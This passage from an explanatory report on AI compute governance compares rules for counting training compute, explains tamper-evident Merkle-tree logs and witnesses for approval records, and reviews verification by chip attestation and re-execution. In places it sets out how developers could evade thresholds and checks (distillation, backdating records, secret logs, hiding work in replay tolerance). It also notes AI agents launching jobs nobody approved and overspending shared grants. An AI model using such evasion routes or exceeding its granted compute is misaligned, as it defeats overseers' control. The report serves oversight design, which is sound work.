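The two standards differ on failed and experimental runs. The annex leaves out compute that helped only because people learned from it. Casper and colleagues count it, since developers arrive at the final model by trial and error. A harder case is a developer who trains five candidates and releases the best. The principles count all five, while Erben and colleagues would count only the final run. The annex does not cover this case, but its reason for counting rejected practice texts seems to apply here too.

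The annex exempts published synthetic data (model-generated text or other material) because nobody can reliably tell it from other public material. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by counting resources that the same developer released shortly before the project, for example within six months. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data altogether, so that companies generating their own data are treated like those buying it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals include synthetic data in the total.

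In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than training on them. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. They would count both, as would Casper and colleagues. The annex's rule on private synthetic data should cover the attempts too. The annex exempts training a reward model, which scores the attempts, but leaves open whether running that model counts. Chen and colleagues included the chips that ran their judge models, which added about 6 percent to the total.

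Experts disagree more about safety training than about safety testing, which both standards exempt. Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests updates its parameters, so the compute it uses counts under the annex. Casper and colleagues would exempt safety training if the developer can show an auditor that it doesn't also improve capabilities. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting it because its effects on safety and capabilities are hard to separate.

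### Fine-tuning and the 15 percent proposal

Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, that adapts an existing model. Both standards count a developer's own fine-tuning, and the Commission's one-third rule covers fine-tuning by another company. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed a lower limit for the United States, where President Biden's order was then in force. Fine-tuning would count toward the 10^26 threshold once it totaled more than 15 percent of the original training compute. The limit was meant to separate ordinary adaptation, which typically takes less than 1 percent, from retraining presented as fine-tuning.

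The 15 percent figure is based on data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how language models improve with compute. In that data, a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction error, varies by about 1 percent by chance. A developer therefore needs a drop of about 2 percent to be 95 percent sure that an improvement is real. Loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2 percent drop takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute. That is an increase of 14.4 percent, rounded up to 15.

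This measurement shows how much general training it takes to reduce a model's average error. Fine-tuning can improve particular skills with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite evidence that 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute can drastically improve performance on some tasks.

The rule would also make the official total jump suddenly. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning with 14 percent of that compute would add nothing to the total, while 16 percent would bring it to 1.04 × 10^26, above the threshold. According to the paper, the rule would reach models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but such a model would need more than five times its original compute in fine-tuning to reach 10^26.

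*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only one of them, the draft by Scher and colleagues, sets a numerical limit on compute added after the original training.

### Distilled, merged and low-precision models

When a model is distilled, the annex exempts the parent model's training compute, but Casper and colleagues count it. They note that DeepSeek reported direct costs below $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 without including its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut training compute by up to about ten times. They propose, among other options, regulating any distilled model whose parent exceeded the threshold. But if the parent is counted in full, a company that distilled five small models from one parent of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would report all five as above 10^25 FLOP after only one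 large run.

Developers can also average the parameters of several models, or start a new model from an old one's parameters. The annex includes the compute used to produce the earlier parameters but leaves open whether to count a shared earlier model once or repeatedly. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialized versions with another 10^24 each, and averages them. Counting the base once gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting it for each version gives 1.4 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base once. Casper and colleagues would exempt an open model that somebody else trained, though special rules might apply if that model had already passed the threshold.

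Thomson's total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't include the original training of Qwen3.5-397B. Adding it would push the total past 10^25 FLOP only if that training took more than about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With 17 billion active parameters, that would mean training on about 94 trillion tokens.

Switching from 16-bit to lower-precision 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. Since the annex counts every operation equally, an 8-bit run counts for about twice as many FLOP as a 16-bit run on the same chips, at the same utilization and for the same time. A developer who entered the 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run would report about half the true total.

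Erben and colleagues also count all precisions equally, because models trained with the same FLOP perform almost as well at lower precision. But they suggest that training with 1-bit numbers could lower the factor of 6 in the architecture formula to about 0.16, which would bring a run the size of Llama's down to 10^24 FLOP. They derived the 0.16 from energy use, not from a count of operations, so it is hard to reconcile with counting all precisions equally. The seven principles do not address precision, but they include every operation the chips carry out, even multiplications by zero.

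### One ambiguous item

Suppose Company C plans a model for the EU market and lists its expected compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Item | Compute | EU annex | Seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.7 | Counts | Counts |
| Private practice texts, including rejected ones | 0.9 | Counts | Counts |
| Running the judge model | 0.7 | Unclear | Counts |
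| Failed early run | 1.2 | Excluded | Counts |
| Training the teacher model | 5.0 | Excluded | Counts |
| Safety tests | 0.1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Total | | 9.6 or 10.3 | 16.5 |

The judge model accounts for only 7 percent of the larger EU total, but whether Company C has to notify the Commission depends on whether that compute is counted. The company's safest choice is to count it and notify.

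Both totals leave out inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference, found that no existing threshold regime imposes obligations on inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is economical can usually replace about 99 percent of the training compute.

### Margin of error and documents

The Commission's 30 percent margin is a share of the reported figure. If Company C reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. Even if the developer stays within the margin, we can be certain that the true total is below the threshold only when the reported figure is under 7.7 × 10^24, and that it is above the threshold only when the reported figure exceeds 1.43 × 10^25.

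Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total compute, unless the regulator asked about them. They argue that a fifth matters little because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. But with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could avoid crossing it by reporting a run of 1.2 × 10^25 as 9.7 × 10^24. The Commission's annex has no such allowance.

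The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Erben and colleagues also want records of the chips, utilization, duration and model design. They would accept averages instead of logs for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 some hardware fails about every half hour. To satisfy Casper and colleagues as well, a developer would have to justify every estimate and exemption. In practice, it should keep the following for each stage:

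- the type and number of chips, the start and end times, and the peak speed for the number format used
- the utilization and how the developer measured it
- the number of active parameters and training tokens
- the model it started from, with that model's known or estimated compute
- every item left out of the total, with its estimated compute and the reason
- the version of the rule that it applied

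Developers are most likely to fail to record the compute they exclude from their totals. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change, and a developer with no figure for a failed run could not recalculate its total under a new list.

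## Recording each decision so that it cannot be changed unnoticed

After Company A estimates its total and applies for approval, an official makes a decision and records it. An auditor may not read that record for three years. By then the official may have left, the rule may have changed, and someone may want to alter the record. The record therefore needs to contain everything the auditor will need, and the regulator needs to store it in a way that reveals any later change.

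### What one record holds

The regulator approved Company A's run on 3 March. A complete record of that decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Company A |
|---|---|
| Rule version | Approval rule, version 1, with the hash of its text |
| Request | One training run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with the hash of the application and the date it arrived |
| Amount and period | Up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP between 1 April and 30 September |
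| Evidence considered | Architecture estimate, hardware estimate and safety plan, with a hash of each file |
| Decision and reason | Approved, because the two estimates agree within 8 percent and the safety plan covers the expected capabilities |
| Approver | The official's name and office, with a digital signature |
| Expiry | 30 September, when any unused allowance lapses |
| Jobs started | The identifier of each job that relies on the approval |

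Nobody can add to an entry once it is in the log, so Company A records the information for the last row in separate entries. Each time it starts a job, it logs the job's identifier, the chips the job runs on and the approval number. An auditor can then add up the compute used by the jobs under that approval and compare the total with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A company can use the same fields for its internal decisions. If a research director lends a team 5,000 chips for 30 days, the director records the amount as 3.6 million GPU-hours and the rule as the company's allocation policy.

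The evidence row may need more than one hash. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed a record for a funding agency that uses a language model to help score proposals. The agency separately hashes the file the applicant sent and the cleaned-up version the model read. With only one of these hashes, an insider could feed the model an edited proposal and nobody could tell afterward. A compute regulator has the same problem if staff summarize a long application for the official who decides, so its record should include hashes of both the application and the summary.

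### Refusals, overrides and corrections

If a regulator logs only approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the regulator refused Company D for a fault that it overlooked in Company A's application. Refusals therefore need entries with the same fields as approvals. Each application should also get its own entry when it arrives, because otherwise the regulator could delay it for two months and later misstate the arrival date.

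Emergencies need a process that doesn't wait for a full review. Suppose a duty engineer gives a security team 500 extra chips at 2 a.m. to fix a vulnerability that attackers are already using. She logs an override with her name, the reason and an expiry 48 hours away. Her manager reviews it the next day and logs the result as another entry. An auditor can then count the overrides and check how many were reviewed. Forty in a month would probably mean that managers are using overrides to avoid the ordinary process.

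An official who enters 10^25 instead of 10^26 should leave the entry unchanged and add a second one that cites the first, gives the correct figure and explains the mistake. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, treats corrections this way in a general design for logs of signed statements. The issuer registers a new statement about the same subject, and readers see both.

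The design also requires the log's operator to register its admission rules in the log and to apply the latest registered version. A compute regulator could do the same with the approval rule. If version 2 is entry 350 and Company B's exemption is entry 290, everyone can see that the exemption was recorded first.

### Jobs that AI agents start

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, make the approver field harder to fill in. A research director might give a planning agent 10,000 GPU-hours for experiments. The planning agent divides the work among other agents, and one of them submits a job overnight. No person approved that job, and the scheduler may have only the name of the agent that submitted it.

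*HDP* (2026) proposes a token that travels with the task. It records who gave the authorization and the scope they set, and each agent that receives the task adds a signed record of the hand-off. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the whole chain. The token is less useful when the scope is vague. If the director's scope is "run experiments", almost any job fits it, so she should state a number of GPU-hours, a project and an end date.

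Agents working in parallel can also exceed a valid grant. Suppose 3,000 GPU-hours remain and five agents each request 2,000. If all five check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough, and together they use 10,000. Under *Provable Authority* (2026), the system reserves the amount against the total before it issues a single-use credential. The first agent gets 2,000 GPU-hours, and the other four are refused because only 1,000 remain. In *Mandato* (2026), a person similarly signs a mandate and software enforces it on every action, but the paper gives a plan for evaluating the design rather than results.

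The cluster should start a job only after the log has stored the entry, or a crash could leave a running job without a record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this step in software that records policy decisions, and treats safe storage as an explicit choice for each request because it adds delay. A short delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks.

### From a hash chain to a tree

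A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, is the simplest way to make later changes detectable. If somebody edits entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 4. Updating entry 4 breaks the match with entry 5, and so on to the end. Anyone who wrote down the latest hash before the edit can see that the same entry now has a different hash.

To confirm that entry 3 is in a chain of a million, a reader must follow all the later links. A Merkle tree makes that check much shorter. The log's operator hashes every record, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, called the root.

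This example uses eight authorizations. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so it combines two values with a toy rule: multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The first row shows the hashes of the eight records.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 27, 80, 33, 9, 61, 52 |
| Pairs | 51 (records 1–2), 41 (3–4), 62 (5–6), 47 (7–8) |
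| Groups of four | 40 (records 1–4), 15 (5–8) |
| Root | 25 |

For example, 12 and 45 give 36 + 315 = 351, which becomes 51. The regulator publishes only the root, 25.

Suppose the company named in the third record wants to show a data center that its authorization is in the log. The company gives the data center the record and three hashes: 80 for record 4, 51 for records 1–2, and 15 for records 5–8. The data center hashes the record and gets 27. It then combines 27 with 80 to get 41, 51 with 41 to get 40, and 40 with 15 to get 25. That matches the published root, so the record is in the log. The three hashes from the company are called an inclusion proof, and they let the data center check this record without seeing the other seven.

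Suppose somebody at the regulator later raises the amount in the third record from 1.5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record's hash changes from 27 to 72, which changes the value for records 3–4 to 76, the value for records 1–4 to 85, and the root to 60. Anyone who kept the old root can see that something changed.

Under the toy rule, a forger could easily make the edited record give the old root by claiming that record 4 has the hash 75, since 72 and 75 also combine to 41. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

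### Checking that the log only grows

The operator regularly signs a small file, called the signed tree head, that contains the current size of the tree, its root and the time. A reader needs to keep only the latest one.

Adding a record changes the root, just as editing one does, so readers need a way to tell the two apart. For example, a journalist saves the tree head in May, when the log has six records and its root is 54. In June the log has eight records and its root is 25. The operator sends her three values: 40 for records 1–4, 62 for records 5–6, and 47 for records 7–8. She combines 40 and 62 to get 54, the May root. She then combines 62 and 47 to get 15, and 40 and 15 to get 25, the June root. Both roots can be computed from the same 40 and 62, so the first six records have not changed. If the operator had altered the third record between May and June, the value for records 1–4 would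 be 85, and combining it with 62 would give 89 instead of 54.

This second kind of proof is called a consistency proof. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives exact procedures for both kinds, with a worked example on a tree of seven records. Its procedures add one byte before hashing a record and a different byte before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

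The proofs stay small because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. For a million records, the path to the root has about 20 levels, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. An inclusion proof is therefore 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof is at most 21 hashes. Doubling the log to two million records would add one hash to each proof. For a million records, the operator has to store about two million hashes for the whole tree, or 64 megabytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier result that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

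### Hiding a figure with a random value

Companies will not publish records that reveal their training plans, so a public compute log would mostly hold cryptographic commitments to those records. A commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning nobody can later open it to a different value (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

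A plain hash is binding in practice but, as with Run 17, doesn't hide a figure that people can guess. There are only 360 figures with two significant digits between 1.0 × 10^23 and 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record also includes one of 50 companies and one of 365 dates, there are about 6.6 million combinations, which a laptop can hash in seconds. Adding a random 128-bit value gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities for every guess, and a machine that tried 10^18 per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

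Each record needs its own random value, even if nobody plans to publish the record. The inclusion proof for the third record contained the hash of the fourth, so a company that proves its own record is included also learns the hash of a neighboring record. If that record has no random value, the company can guess its contents and check each guess against the hash.

Committing to each field separately, with a new random value each time, is better still, because a company can then open the FLOP figure for an auditor without opening its safety plan. If it used the same random value twice, opening one field would expose the other to guessing. The company must also keep the random values safe, because a commitment can't be opened without its value. The rule should treat a lost value as a failure to disclose, since companies could otherwise hide information by losing values on purpose. Adding up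 the hidden figures requires a different kind of commitment.

Some information leaks anyway. Birkholz and colleagues warn that outsiders may be able to work out the order in which people made, signed and uploaded records. If a company's entries jump from three a week to forty, rivals will suspect a large project.

### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest operator could keep two trees. For example, a regulator that runs the log could quietly exempt a favored company, then show the auditor a tree that includes the exemption and the public one that doesn't. Each tree would have valid signatures and be consistent with its own earlier versions, so neither the auditor nor the public would find anything wrong on their own. If they compared tree heads, they would see two different roots for the same size, and the two signed tree heads would prove that the operator cheated. Laurie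 and colleagues call this comparison "gossip" and leave its design to others.

Outside parties called witnesses do this comparison routinely. Each witness keeps the last tree head it signed. When the operator sends a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the new tree extends the old. It never reads the records. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, recommends that readers require signatures from a fixed number of witnesses on a fixed list. If readers require four signatures from a list of five witnesses, an operator needs eight signatures to present two conflicting histories, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

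Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, argues that a witness must compare each new tree head with the last one it accepted itself. A proof that one head extends another is not enough, because a cheat can produce such proofs for each of two histories. If the new head doesn't fit the last accepted one, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. Mih also rules out witnesses run by the log's operator, since these are only copies.

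Readers also have to rely on some of the same witnesses. On the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs software signatures, one contributor pointed out that if the person using a log and the person monitoring it trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each of them a different tree. A regulator can prevent this by listing the witnesses in the rule.

Finding the witnesses is harder. The network that transparency.dev describes had 15 devices with trusted custodians, but a single team organized it, and that team wants more independent organizations to join. Google's TrustFabric team also runs development witnesses, but transparency.dev says nobody should rely on them. The software firm Geomys runs a test witness that doesn't page anyone when it fails, according to Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*. A compute regulator would probably have to recruit its own witnesses,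 perhaps a national audit office, a university and a foreign regulator. Each would need few resources, because a witness stores only tree heads.

Witnesses also limit the damage if somebody steals the operator's signing key. The thief can sign new tree heads, but can't change earlier entries without contradicting the heads that witnesses already hold.

### What a late entry looks like

Suppose an official approves Company D's run in July but dates the record 3 March. The tree head of 30 June covers 380 records, and the new record is number 402, so anyone can see that it entered the log after 30 June. No inclusion proof can connect it to the June root or any earlier one.

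Somebody can therefore backdate a record further without detection if the operator publishes tree heads less often. Mih calculates the limit as the interval between tree heads plus the time witnesses take to respond. If the regulator publishes one a day and witnesses take two hours, an official could backdate a record by up to 26 hours. Mih requires operators who publish tree heads to declare the interval in advance, so that people can notice a missing tree head.

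Operators of website certificate logs handle the delay by signing a receipt that promises to add the entry within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. Laurie and colleagues let the operator choose its length. Because the operator may also hand out a tree head as old as that delay, a bad certificate can be in use for twice the delay before anyone can see it in the log, or two days if the delay is 24 hours. A company with a signed receipt can prove that the log accepted its approval, even if the operator later fails to add it.

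An entry may be late for an honest reason, such as a network outage or an official having signed on paper. Birkholz and colleagues caution that readers can't assume entries appear in the order in which people signed them unless the log's rules guarantee it. The regulator could require registration within a day and accept later entries only if they include the signing date, the registration date and a reason for the delay.

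### What happened with website certificates

Certificate Transparency has used this kind of log since 2013. Companies called certificate authorities issue website certificates, which are signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Authorities now submit their certificates to public logs run by several independent organizations. Many browsers reject certificates that lack signed receipts from at least two logs, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

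Before Certificate Transparency logs existed, wrongly issued certificates usually went unnoticed, according to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Evidence from the logs has since led browser makers to stop trusting several certificate authorities.

Somebody has to check the log for improper entries. From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare, which sells a log-monitoring service, missed them until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and its filters were too weak for the number of certificates it handles, so staff had not switched on alerts for all its domains. Staff then mishandled the first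 two reports. Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because much of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged.

Logs can also fail. In June 2021 a single bit flipped in a log called Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, and one entry no longer matched the tree. The operator had already signed a root that included the error. Correcting the tree would have changed that root, and finding a certificate to match the damaged hash would have required breaking SHA-256, so the log had to close. Seven other logs had failed before it. Website visitors noticed none of these failures, because certificates carry receipts from more than one log. Andrew Ayer, who has monitored these logs for nine years, says that in practice the failures have come from innocent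 operational mistakes. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Google's Chrome team requires logs to be available 99 percent of the time and fully correct, and checks them in near real time.

A compute regulator should send each record to at least two logs, as is done with website certificates. The monitoring of website certificates is harder to copy. A website owner knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot a false one in the public logs. Company A can check for approvals in its name that it never requested, but it has no reason to complain about one that was too generous. Outsiders who might complain would see only hashes. Someone therefore has to read the records themselves, and the regulator has to give them access.

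Certificate logs became complete because of rules outside the logs. For years, customers of the certificate authority DigiCert could keep certificates out of the logs, for instance to hide the name of an unannounced product, but browsers would then show warnings. DigiCert set 1 June 2026 as the date it would start logging all newly issued public certificates. The equivalent for compute would be a data center that refuses to start a large job without a log receipt.

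### Standards a regulator can use

The log can use an existing format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, issued the design by Laurie and colleagues as RFC 9162 in December 2021. It is classed as experimental, though it officially replaces the original version, RFC 6962. Some operators have since moved to a different design. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, planned to shut down its RFC 6962 logs on 28 February 2026 and keep only those using the newer Static CT design. McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, reports that the newer design proved more efficient and better suited to very large logs in a year's trial.

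RFC 9162 covers only certificates but notes that the mechanism could log any kind of data. The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, which the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943, is more general and fits compute better. It is part of the IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) project. An issuer signs a statement, and a log checks it against published rules, registers it, and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The sample receipt in RFC 9943, for a log of eight entries, contains three hashes, as in the example above. For compute, the regulator would be the issuer, the statement would be an allocation record, and a data center or an auditor would read it. If a record is too sensitive to send, the issuer can register only its hash.

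The related standards are still unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, editors are preparing the document that defines how software exchanges data with such a log, and the IETF's steering group will consider one receipt format on 17 December 2026.

Mih's draft, dated 31 August 2026, would suit a company that won't share even the hashes of its records. The company keeps the log itself and sends only signed tree heads to outside witnesses. The witnesses learn how many entries the log has and how often the company publishes, though the company can add dummy entries to disguise the count. Witnesses can't look up records, so an auditor has to ask the company for them. The draft has no official standing and expires in March 2027 unless Mih renews it.

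### A signed database or a blockchain

The cheapest alternative is an ordinary database whose operator signs its contents. Amazon does something similar with CloudTrail, which publishes digests of a customer's activity logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) objects that customers must trust Amazon, which doesn't work when Amazon is a party to the dispute. A regulator that suspects a cloud provider of undercounting compute can't settle the question by checking the provider's signature. Likewise, Company D can't rely on the regulator's database if it believes the regulator altered the company's approval.

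On a public blockchain, thousands of computers keep the same list of records, so an operator can't easily show different readers different versions. But *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that blockchain logs need a network of many machines and make users wait until a block is final. A public chain also charges fees, and nobody can remove a confidential record posted by mistake.

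| | Signed database | Log with witnesses | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rewrite the past | The operator, or a thief with its key | The operator, if enough witnesses help | Practically nobody, once a block is final |
| Can readers get different histories? | Yes | Only if witnesses collude or readers trust different ones | Not if they all read the same chain |
| Main burden | Storage | Finding independent witnesses | Fees, delay and permanent mistakes |

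A regulator could also put only the root on a blockchain and keep the records elsewhere, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) does for records of how developers train models. Posting one root a day would add 11,680 bytes of hashes a year. Readers could use the blockchain to check that each root existed on its date, but they would still need consistency proofs to check that each day's tree extends the previous day's.

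A signed database is enough for decisions that only the company cares about. The log with witnesses is better when the parties distrust each other, as a regulator and a developer might. Publishing the log's root on a blockchain each day costs little and would help if the witnesses turned out to be less independent than they seemed.

### What a log cannot show

All these proofs work just as well for a false record. The understated figure for Run 17 would have a valid signature, a correct inclusion proof and four witness signatures. Mih calls the result "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". Bicakci makes the same distinction for decisions, where an auditor can confirm which rubric and file the agency used, but not that the evaluation was fair.

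An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether every job was recorded. If a company hands over entries 3 to 5 and omits entry 4, the hashes won't match, but a job that was never logged leaves no gap. The company could also keep a second, secret log. A cloud provider could refuse to run its customers' unlogged jobs, but a developer that owns its data center can still run its own, and an auditor would need evidence from outside the log to find them.

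## Checking that a declared run is what the chips did

To catch an understated figure such as the one logged for Run 17, an auditor needs evidence from the machines. One source is attestation, a statement signed by hardware about which software it is running. Another is re-execution, in which the auditor reruns a sample of the declared computation and compares the results. The auditor can also install network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a data center's links, and check that the declared work accounts for that traffic.

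### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include these methods in a scheme of six largely independent layers. They intend it for states that agree to limit AI work on thousands of chips over several months, and they think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own.

Attestation belongs to the first layer, the security features inside AI chips. Network taps are the second layer. The third combines re-execution with sensors such as power meters. Re-execution shows whether jobs were declared accurately, and the power readings show whether those jobs account for everything the data center did. The last three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which all depend on people.

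The human layers are closest to ready. A regulator could open a whistleblower channel for Company A's engineers with little preparation, though its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Attestation

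A typical attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it.
3. The auditor sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs that number together with the hashes.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the certificate, and the hashes against a list of approved software.

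The random number prevents the company from sending a report it saved on a day when the chip ran approved software.

A list of hashes doesn't give a FLOP total, so the approved program also has to count its own work. Suppose Company A's run has 100,000 training steps of 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP each. If the signed counter stands at 40,000 steps, the run has used 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The auditor must have read the program to know that the counter is accurate. Baker and colleagues list this kind of code review as an open problem, because a developer may disguise what its code does.

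Attestation is cheap where the chips support it, and some versions are already common because companies want them for their own cybersecurity. Owners might have to replace chips that don't support a secure version. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and its suppliers, and trust that every key stays secret, since anyone who extracts a key can sign false reports. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks on secure enclaves, the protected areas of processors that attestation often relies on. Some of these attacks use physical access to the machine, which a company that owns its data center always has.

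A separate security processor lets an auditor rely less on the AI chip. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes such a setup for two servers with eight H100s each. An added chip starts before the server does, checks the firmware (the low-level software built into components) and signs the power readings. The server's own processors attest the software and the loaded model. Another machine in the cluster compares all of this with a signed list of jobs. The startup wants its estimate of compute from power use to be within 10 percent of benchmarks. That accuracy would expose Run 17, whose true total was 50 percent above the declared one, but not a run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP declared as 9.6 × 10^25, a gap of about 5 percent.

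Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) designs put a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, where it can inspect what passes in and out and apply rules the parties have agreed on. The processor could stop Company A's run at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas ordinary attestation would only report that the run had passed the limit. The parties could also update the rules without replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues group flexHEG with network taps because the device intercepts data exchanged between chips, and they note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

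### Re-executing part of a run

Shavit's 2023 design combines a small change to the chips with rerunning part of the training. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the code, the settings, the training data in order, and saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Later, an inspector examines a sample of chips and asks the developer to show which run each fingerprint came from. The inspector then trains from one checkpoint on the next stretch of declared data and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

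The storage and computing needed for an audit depend on the time between checkpoints. A training checkpoint normally stores about 12 bytes per parameter, including the running averages used to update the parameters. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each checkpoint would take up 4.9 terabytes, and hourly checkpoints over a 60-day run would take up about 7 petabytes. An auditor with 512 similar chips would need about 32 hours to replay one hour of work by 16,384 chips.

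Checking single steps takes much less compute. The developer could publish a commitment to the weights after every step and keep only the hourly checkpoints. When the auditor picks a step, the developer recomputes the weights just before it from the last checkpoint and gives them to the auditor. If a step takes ten seconds on the full cluster, the auditor's 512 chips can repeat it in about five minutes. But the scheme fails if the developer can't reproduce its steps exactly, since the recomputed weights wouldn't match the commitment.

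An auditor can also retrain the whole model and search for the first point where the new run differs from the declared one. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, both sides store their weights in Merkle trees. If the final weights differ, they compare the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,024 saved checkpoints, ten comparisons find the stretch of training where the runs first differ. The method roughly doubles the compute used for training, so it suits a serious dispute better than a routine audit.

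A developer's declaration can be false even if every sampled stretch of the run replays correctly. The developer might invent training data that moves the weights from one declared checkpoint to the next, when the real run used other data. Baker and colleagues want tests that detect code and data designed for this purpose. Re-execution also can't show that the chips did nothing else at the time.

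### Why an honest replay can fail

AI chips round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then subtracts 100, it gets 0. If it subtracts 100 from 100 and then adds 0.4, it gets 0.4. This also happens on real hardware. The sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 should equal 0.002, which is what Nvidia's A100 gives, but the L40S gives 0. Over a long training run, such differences build up into different weights.

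If an auditor accepts results that are nearly right, a cheat can hide information in the difference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Naci Cankaya of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested whether auditors need this tolerance for inference. The tests used models from several developers, rented Nvidia chips and ordinary software. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the chip model, the software versions, the number format of the weights, the division of work among chips and the batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) stayed the same. Two separate A100 cards also gave identical results.

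The only exceptions were a few older routines for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. A company can avoid those routines. Of the other conditions, only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the company has to log one extra whole number each time the chips run it.

The auditor doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, and used it to predict every bit of a full pass through Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimized for speed. The alternative is to make the chips always add numbers in the same order. One such approach reduced throughput by about 20 percent, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own version.

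Exact rounding can also reveal undeclared work. If a company adds a secret request to a batch, the results for the declared requests usually change slightly, and the replay no longer matches. But Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the results when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so this check might miss a secret request batched with long prompts.

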